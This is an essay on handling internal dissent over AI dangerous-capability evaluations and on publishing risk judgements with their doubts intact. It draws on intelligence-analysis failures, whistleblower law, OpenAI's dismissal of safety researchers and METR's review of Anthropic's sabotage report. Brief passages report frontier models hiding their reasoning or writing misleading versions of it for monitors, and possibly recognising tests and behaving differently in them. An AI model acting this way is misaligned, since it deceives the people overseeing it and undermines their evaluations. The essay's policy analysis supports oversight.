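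The agency could find out more by checking whether objectors' appraisals changed after they objected, and comparing any change with that of similar colleagues over the same years. An AI company could make the same comparison and include bonuses and project assignments. If objectors' ratings fell no more than their colleagues', publishing the result would reassure staff better than a promise that nobody will retaliate.

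Non-concurrence may be the more useful of the two procedures for AI. A tester could attach an objection to the draft system card, and whoever approves the card would have to answer it before signing. This procedure needs no panel, and it ties the objection to a specific sentence in the card.

### Two investigations of Central Command

In 2015, analysts at US Central Command bypassed their managers and complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that senior intelligence officers at the command were editing reports to make the war against the Islamic State look more successful than it was.

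A survey gave them some support. Every year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks analysts across the government about the objectivity of their work. In 2015, 40% of the Central Command analysts who responded said that someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis in the past year. More than half said that the command's procedures hampered objective analysis.

These figures show that the analysts distrusted their managers, but they don't measure how much intelligence was distorted. If 40 of 100 analysts worked on one notorious report, a single bad edit could produce a figure of 40%, and so could a hundred separate bad edits to the work of those 40 people. The survey would have been more informative if it had recorded the number of incidents, which report each concerned, and whether the change made the war look better or worse.

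In August 2016 a task force of House Republicans found that the command's reports had been consistently more optimistic than events and other agencies' analysis justified. In a separate inquiry, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee agreed that the process had been too closed to dissenting views but found no sign that the White House had ordered optimistic reports. Early in 2017 the inspector general reported that investigators had not substantiated the most serious charge, that officers had falsified intelligence, and had found little evidence that anyone had deliberately suppressed or distorted it. The inspector general did find that analysts widely believed this was happening, and blamed much of that belief on poor communication and leadership.

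Both findings can be true, because the task force mainly compared the reports with events, while the inspector general looked for intent. Commanders who sincerely believed the war was going well, and who trusted their own troops' accounts more than the analysts' sources, would have produced overly optimistic reports without meaning to deceive anyone. Each body also had reasons to favor the conclusion it reached. The Republicans were investigating a command that served a Democratic president, and the inspector general belonged to the department under investigation.

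The complaint reached people with authority, so it gets the second grade, but the inspector general took about a year and a half to answer it. An inquiry into whether someone is guilty has to be slow and fair to the accused. A tester who thinks a rule-out is wrong needs someone to check it within a week, whether or not anyone misbehaved. A company should therefore check the rule-out first and investigate any misconduct separately.

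### Ombudsmen who can listen but not overrule

In 1992, after the row over Robert Gates's nomination, the CIA created an ombudsman to handle complaints about slanted analysis. The 2004 intelligence law requires the director of national intelligence to make someone available to counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and, where appropriate, start an inquiry. None of these powers allows this ombudsman to restore a deleted paragraph or stop publication. The director also chooses the ombudsman, which is a problem if the complaint is about the director.

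Barry Zulauf, who held the post in 2020, examined the intelligence on foreign interference in that year's US election and reported in January 2021 that he had found pressure in two directions. Russia analysts complained that officials had toned down their warnings. China analysts seemed reluctant to describe Chinese activity as interference, partly because they disliked the Trump administration's policies and didn't want to support them. The two groups had also applied different standards to similar behaviour.

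A channel for individual complaints might well have missed this useful finding, because an analyst who softens a judgement to frustrate a president won't file a complaint about it. Zulauf found the problem because he could compare the work of several teams. But he reported two months after the election, and his report divided officials. John Ratcliffe, the director, used it to argue that the agencies had understated China's influence.

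An ombudsman at an AI company would need at least two powers that American ombudsmen lack. The first is to attach a note to an evaluation, without anyone's consent, before the executive decides on the release. The second is to take a complaint to the board, which alone could dismiss the ombudsman. A power to block releases would be harder to justify, because everybody would then lobby the ombudsman, including staff who hope to stop a model for reasons that have little to do with its tests.

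### What AI companies promise and what the law adds

Until May 2024, OpenAI discouraged dissent by asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatening to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting and policy, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped these terms after reporters revealed them, and later that year published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation.

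Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also decides some rule-outs, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic partly addressed this conflict of interest by promising a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. But a tester might not see a disagreement over evidence as a complaint about conduct, so it would help to let technical objections go to the board too.

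California and the European Union now give some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
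| Whom they protect | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
| What people can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | A breach of the AI Act |
| Who can receive the report | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public, if those fail or the danger is imminent |
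| What reply they require | Large developers must send anonymous internal reporters a monthly update | An acknowledgement within seven days, and feedback generally within three months |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send internal reports to their officers and directors every quarter, which handles the third step better than most agencies do. But a lot can change in AI within a quarter. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two months after judging a similar model too risky for general use.

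SB 53 doesn't clearly cover a software engineer who comes across a hidden test result, since assessing risk isn't the engineer's job. The EU rules cover the engineer, but only for reporting breaches of the law, and a badly reasoned conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability may not be a breach. Neither law helps much with ordinary disagreement about evidence, such as whether five attempts at a task were enough, so a company has to provide for that itself.

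The laws also do more for people who warn of danger than for people who think a danger is exaggerated. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could report a fabricated warning. But someone who thinks the biology team overstated its results may fear the disapproval of colleagues more than retaliation by managers, and no statute protects against that disapproval. Internal channels should accept both kinds of objection, and companies should count each kind separately.

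New York's City Council is considering letting whistleblowers collect part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A reward gives people a reason to exaggerate, but if it depends on a successful prosecution, they have a stronger reason to bring good evidence. The reward would have to be large to matter. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what they collect. At those rates, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would yield $100,000 to $300,000, which is probably less than many AI researchers would lose by being fired.

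### The testimony of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected rivals to move faster, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

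Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He thus confirmed that the company's own staff believe in the danger, but he disputed the charge that it was behaving irresponsibly, saying he believed it was "trying its best".

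Politicians and executives responded within days. US lawmakers called for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Dario Amodei said that slowing down by even a year or two to do safety research could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow. The break-in at Hugging Face had already put all of them under pressure, so nobody can say how much Coxon influenced their responses.

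On 5 October Coxon testified to New York's City Council, alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Coxon said that the companies moved fast and fixed things later, and that he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, among them. The representatives stressed their commitment to safety and were open to some of the council's proposals. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked for the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% were all unacceptable, which Menin called flippant.

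Coxon's allegations, as reported, concern the companies' culture and the direction of the industry. They don't include a falsified test or hidden result that an investigator could check, which limits what his testimony can establish about dangerous-capability evaluations. He may still be right, and Hubinger's reply makes the core of his warning hard to dismiss as one man's grievance. But his forecast that loss of control is more likely than not is an opinion, and Hubinger, with similar access, gave a much lower figure for a related but narrower outcome.

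Hubinger, a senior researcher, stayed in his job at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with a departing critic. That is strong evidence that the company doesn't punish all public criticism, though it doesn't prove that a junior tester could speak as freely.

### What two dozen insiders told Axios

In November a larger group spoke anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared executives would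 put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show how common the fear is. The two companies employ thousands of people, worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and not every source was necessarily an employee. Mills's account is better evidence of a serious internal argument than of which side has more support.

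The leaks do not show that the internal channels failed, because some of the sources may have objected internally, received a reasoned answer and remained unconvinced. The companies could find out by asking staff a question that American intelligence analysts answer every year: has anyone tried to distort or suppress your findings in the past 12 months? An outside body should run the survey, keep the answers anonymous and ask which way each attempt would have shifted the findings. If the companies then published the figures, readers would not have to guess from leaks.

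### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

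OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

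The researchers had given their account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the company's norms as they then stood. The three cases differ:

| Researcher | Reason each says OpenAI gave, or the conduct they think was at issue | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; he says he was told this orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and policies for the investigation were still developing as it went on |
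| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Sharing material with outsiders during work on joint commitments between companies | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior staff supported the work |

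They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about OpenAI models whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak because nobody knows what is allowed.

The accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say that the company was still working them out during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI has dated copies of the policies and the disputed messages, which would do much to settle this. It may have good reasons not to publish them, such as the researchers' privacy, a possible lawsuit or secrets in the messages, but without them an outsider can't tell which side is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in a flattering account, and OpenAI has an interest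 in showing that it didn't punish people for helping an investigator.

Some of the remaining contradictions may not be real. Korbak says OpenAI objected to *how* he communicated with METR, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it didn't dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, the company's public explanation was at least incomplete.

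The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, but it limited which employees some of the assessors could talk to. Those limits don't show why OpenAI dismissed the three, since a company that had just found real breaches of confidentiality would probably tighten its rules too.

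### When a confidentiality rule and a dissent channel collide

The dismissals could silence people even if the managers really punished only the mishandling of information and the researchers really believed they were doing their jobs. A researcher who sends an evaluator the log that proves a monitor was off can meet the test for the dissent channel, which is whether the concern was honest, and still break the confidentiality rule, which depends on where the information went.

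The researcher can't easily avoid revealing confidential information by leaving the log out, because a manager can dismiss an objection without evidence as opinion. The stronger the evidence of danger, the more likely it is to contain something confidential, such as a training method or an unfixed flaw.

The company also can't let everyone decide for themselves what is safe to share. A well-meaning researcher who misjudges this could help a rival or an attacker, and the information could not be recovered. The company can't promise never to dismiss anyone who has raised a concern either, because an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could then file an objection for protection.

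Colleagues usually can't read the investigation, but they know that three people who worked on safety, two of them in contact with outsiders, lost their jobs within days. A colleague who thinks it is 80% likely that OpenAI had good grounds may still keep quiet because of the 20% chance that it didn't.

Vague rules are hardest on the people whose work most often brings them close to a violation. Suppose an employee exchanges 30 messages a month with an outside evaluator, and each has a 1% chance of later counting as a violation. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one violation each month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A sensible person would send fewer messages or ask a lawyer about every one. Either would slow an investigation, even though nobody had told the employee to withhold anything from the evaluator.

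California's SB 53 stops developers from using their policies to prevent protected disclosures, but only disclosures to listed recipients, which don't include outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher could lawfully take a qualifying concern to the state attorney general and still break company rules by sending the same information to the evaluator the company hired to look into it.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. A good rule would name the people at each evaluator who may receive confidential material and list the kinds of material that staff can send without asking. For anything else, an employee would ask a designated person and get a written answer within a day. If the answer was no, an employee who disagreed could take the unredacted material to a member of the board's safety committee, who could read it without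 the information leaving the company.

Before a company fires anyone who works on evaluations or has recently filed an objection, somebody outside that person's management chain should read the evidence and check whether the company has treated similar breaches by other staff the same way. If an engineer on a product team once forwarded a confidential file to a supplier and got a warning, a safety researcher who did much the same should not lose their job. The company should also give the employee its reasons in writing. It could then tell the remaining staff, without naming anyone or revealing secrets, which rule the employee broke and what would have been allowed.

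## Publishing the judgement with its doubts intact

An objection can survive every internal review and still be left out of the public version. In the autumn of 2002, the American and British governments each published a paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on secret assessments. Both papers expressed more certainty than the assessments did, and hardly anyone outside government could compare the published versions with the secret ones.

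### The American estimate and the public paper

The CIA released its public paper about a week before Congress was due to vote on using force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller, 2004) and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared the paper with the classified estimate.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
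|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The same words without "We judge that"; a new phrase raises their possible use against the US |
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including those four |
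| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| A new drone | Probably meant to spread biological agents; a footnote records the Air Force's disagreement | "Most analysts" think so; no footnote |
| When Iraq would use its weapons | Low confidence in any forecast; Iraq seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the US for now | Nothing |

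The deputy director of the CIA had asked for a public paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting and four months before senators requested the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a July draft as a sign that the publicity came before the analysis. A CIA military analyst wrote the early drafts for Paul Pillar, then the agencies' senior officer for the region. When the estimate was nearly ready, Pillar's deputy adapted its key judgements for the public.

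Pillar had told the analyst to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name would go on the paper. He told the senators' staff that this was purely a matter of style, and that the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was a judgement. But a 1998 paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed its doubts, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". In 2006 Pillar told PBS that he regretted his part in a paper meant to strengthen the case for war.

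Some of the doubts were already gone when he and his deputy began. In the estimate's key judgements, the agencies stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst told the senators' staff that the sentence should have begun with "we assess", as it did in the body of the text. A State Department analyst added that many readers stop at the key judgements.

The agencies had a reason for not naming the dissenters. If Iraq learned that American experts thought its aluminium tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the public paper mentioned that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, which revealed the possible cover story anyway. It hid only who those specialists were, so readers couldn't tell that they included the government's own centrifuge experts.

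Some cuts made the paper less alarming, such as the removal of a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. That is evidence against a plan to exaggerate everything. But the senators concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. According to the National Security Archive, the government didn't release a second version of the estimate until July 2003, when American troops were already in Baghdad.

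### Forty-five minutes

In Britain, one sentence about Iraq's weapons changed several times in two weeks. On 9 September 2002, the Joint Intelligence Committee reported intelligence that Iraqi units might have chemical and biological munitions "ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". In the main text of the 16 September draft dossier, Iraq's forces "may be able" to deploy such weapons within 45 minutes. By 19 September, the wording was "are able". The claim appears in four places in the published dossier, including Tony Blair's foreword. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Chilcot, traced the drafts.

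The intelligence came second-hand from a single source and seems to have concerned battlefield munitions. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a body of British parliamentarians, made the point about munitions in a 2003 report summarised in the UK government's *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction*. An artillery shell that can reach a firing position in 45 minutes threatens an invading army but not London, and the dossier didn't explain this. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, had e-mailed colleagues to ask what headline "we want" in the Evening Standard on publication day, and the paper ran "45 minutes from attack".

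John Scarlett, the committee's chairman, was in charge of the text, and he weakened some claims and strengthened others. He toned down the passage on aluminium tubes. When Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, asked whether they could write that Iraq had "secured" uranium from Africa, the dossier kept "sought". But Scarlett gave way on a more important point. The draft of 19 September stated that Saddam Hussein would use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Jonathan Powell called this "a bit of a problem", because it supported the argument that there was no threat unless the West attacked. Scarlett removed the condition. He later said he had used his professional judgement, and that recent intelligence showed Saddam also wanted the weapons to dominate his neighbours. That may be true, but he reconsidered the passage only because Powell,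 a political adviser, disliked what it implied.

Campbell wrote most of the foreword after talking to Blair. One official had advised that it could be "as loaded as we like" as long as it was consistent with the dossier. Blair wrote in it that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, but the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments had not established that. An early draft of the foreword stated that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London. The published version omitted that sentence, and the Intelligence and Security Committee regretted that the dossier had nothing like it.

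That committee nevertheless found that nobody had put political pressure on the intelligence chiefs. Lord Butler blamed the arrangement more than the people. Scarlett's committee had written its September assessment for military planners, who need to hear about the worst case. The drafters then reused its judgements in a public argument and dropped what Butler, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, called the "caveats on the intelligence". The dossier carried the committee's authority, so readers trusted it more than the evidence deserved. Butler and Chilcot both wanted governments to keep the assessment separate from the case for a policy.

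When an AI company launches a model, it publishes the testers' findings in the system card, and its marketing staff write the announcement that most people read. A company could let the head of testing veto any sentence about test results in the announcement. Journalists could help by quoting the system card.

Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that, since Butler's report, each British assessment has had a box on its front page about the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. This is a good idea for system cards too, because readers are much less likely to miss a doubt on the first page than one on page 140.

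### What "likely" means to a reader

Even a caveat that editors leave in can mislead, because people disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

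Intelligence Community Directive 203 now ties seven expressions to ranges:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

A scale like this helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the Directive's terms on 924 people. One group saw only the words, one could open a table of the ranges, one could see a range by moving the mouse over the word, and one read the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". On average, people's interpretations matched the Directive 32% of the time with the words alone and 66% of the time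 with the ranges in brackets. Even with the brackets, then, about a third of interpretations fell outside the intended range. Neither the table nor the pop-up helped much, so a company that defines "unlikely" in an appendix does little for its readers.

Other languages have the same problem. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 people, including statisticians, to put numbers on 29 expressions, and the answers varied widely even within each group. The numbers for opposite expressions weren't symmetrical either, so someone who takes "likely" to mean 70% may not take "unlikely" to mean 30%. Translation can also change a report's meaning. In one experiment described in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), German accountants attached lower probabilities than Americans did to the expressions in international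 accounting standards.

The Directive also tells analysts not to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The probability is how likely the event is, while the level of confidence depends on the evidence behind that estimate. A tester might put the chance that a model can take over a network at 10% after months of work or after one afternoon. The estimate made in an afternoon is more likely to change soon, so readers should know how much work went into the one they are given.

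### "Very low but not negligible" and "cannot rule out"

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but put no number on the phrase. If Anthropic meant one in 100,000 and METR meant one in 200, their estimates differed by a factor of 500 and nobody could tell from the phrase.

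The Directive's scale doesn't help here because it stops at 1%. That is fine for most questions about foreign governments. But for a hypothetical event that would kill a million people, a 1% chance means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one. Developers need steps below 1%, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000".

Small risks also accumulate. If a company releases ten models and each is "very unlikely" (5–20%) to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one causes it is between 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the risks are independent. A developer should therefore state the period and number of models its estimate covers.

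"Cannot rule out" is worse, because it is compatible with almost any probability. In their assessment of 9 September 2002, British intelligence officials admitted that nothing indicated Iraq had considered using chemical or biological agents in terrorist attacks, but added that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the death of a British weapons expert in 2003, wrote much the same about whether Blair's wishes had subconsciously influenced Scarlett. Readers can take either sentence as a warning or as a formality.

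The phrase "cannot rule out" is useful in a safety framework. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, it meant that the evidence was too weak to exclude that capability, so precautions should follow. The phrase is a sensible trigger for a decision, but it describes the danger poorly. Campaigners can quote it as if the company had confessed, and readers learn to skip it when a company puts it in every system card. The testers could add their estimate: "We cannot rule this out, and we think the chance is between 5% and 15%."

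Testers can honestly give a wide range if they object, as many will, that they have no basis for such a number. If the team can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, the public ought to know that, because "very low" suggests that the team knows more than it does.

### What to print

For the invented test of whether a model could break into corporate networks, a rule-out might look like this:

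| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | One attacker with ordinary programming skills can't use this model to take over an up-to-date company network |
| Probability that the claim is true | 90–95% |
| Evidence for | With its refusals switched off, the model solved 4 of 20 tasks in ten attempts each |
| Evidence against | On three failed tasks it found the flaw but ran out of time |
| Untested conditions | Networks with old, unrepaired flaws; large teams of agents; further training by the attacker |
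| Dissent | One tester puts the probability at 70% and explains why in her own words |
| Editors | The testing team wrote the text; the legal department changed two sentences, both shown in an appendix |
| Removed | The names of two software flaws, until their makers repair them; the removal does not affect the probability |

The summary should include the claim, the probability, the untested conditions and the dissent, because many people read no further. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave the result of the staff survey as 0 of 16 without saying that five people had first answered otherwise. METR thought the result was somewhat overstated because only the system card disclosed those earlier answers.

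The evidence should include results both with and without the model's safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of a set of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A card that reported only the knowledge scores would have made the models look equally risky, but leaving those scores out would have hidden what an attacker could get from o1 by defeating its safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute.

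An outside reviewer can also keep doubts visible by rating the conclusion separately from the argument, because a single "agree" would conceal them. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of sabotage risk and with three of the four general claims behind it. It recorded its position as "uncertain" on the fourth, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also disclosed that it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

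### Judging what the developer removed

Outsiders can't read a redacted passage, but someone who has read it can tell them whether it matters. METR asked four questions about the redactions in the sabotage report:

1. How much did Anthropic redact, and what sort of material was it?
2. Is the stated reason correct?
3. Does the redaction strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
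4. Does the hidden material bear on any point where METR disagrees with the company?

There were five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the labels were mostly fair, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the hidden text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

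The fourth question is the most useful. If the answer is yes, the reviewer should at least say which conclusion depends on the hidden material and in which direction it points.

All four questions apply only to text that somebody wrote and then blacked out. Anthropic also told METR things that it never put in the report, and METR did not review whether they should have been included. Some of them came out in METR's own review. For instance, an experiment on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks had flawed methods, and the model probably did worse than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. The report's redactions would not have alerted readers to any of this. A developer could list what it told the reviewer but left out of the report, even if only by topic.

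Correcting a report can also erase evidence of its earlier flaws. Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. If METR had published only its second review, the public would have seen the improved report and a milder review, but not the objections METR had dropped. METR published both reviews and a list of those objections. One of the significant ones was that Anthropic's main argument covered bad goals that arise in reinforcement learning and neglected earlier stages of training. Readers can also see that METR still thought the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities.

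METR wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it. Companies could similarly keep each old version of a system card online, with the date and reason for every change.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 makes some of this compulsory. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it may not cover the developer of an equally capable model trained with fewer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days, any significant change to it and the reasons for the change. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state's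 emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see that summary.

A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably cover an invented test result, but it might not cover the kind of editing the CIA did in 2002. A company that cut "we judge" from its summary could argue, as Pillar did, that it was only tidying the style. The law does not require probabilities, dissents or names of editors, and a summary can comply while leaving out the evidence against its conclusion.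 A regulator could fix much of this by requiring the company's head of testing to certify that the summary expresses no more certainty than the full assessment.

### Would a locked copy help?

Some details should stay secret, such as how testers got a model to improve a virus, how a new training method works, or the test tasks themselves. A company's lawyers may worry that a frank estimate such as "3% chance" will be read out in court after an accident, which could push staff towards vaguer language.

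The company could deposit the complete version with someone it doesn't control, such as a state agency or an outside assessor. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After an accident, investigators could then establish what the company had known. Under SB 53 the company keeps the full text itself, which is a weaker safeguard.

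The American estimate shows the limits of this remedy. Members of Congress could read the classified version in secure rooms before they voted on the war. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Those who did could not tell the public what it contained. A restricted copy is therefore of little use before a decision unless someone is required to read it and allowed to discuss its contents.

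The holder should compare the two versions before the release and publish a short verdict, for example: "The public summary is more confident than the full assessment about cyberattacks." This verdict would reveal no method or trade secret. The holder would need technical staff, secure storage and enough independence to publish a verdict the company dislikes, and few organisations have all three. For the most dangerous biology, a government laboratory may be the only safe place for the details, though the officials it reports to may prefer a particular verdict.

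The reasons for secrecy also stop applying over time. Naming a software flaw is dangerous until the software's maker fixes it, and a training method may be common knowledge within a year or two. Each redaction could carry a date on which the company must either publish the passage or explain to the holder why it still can't.
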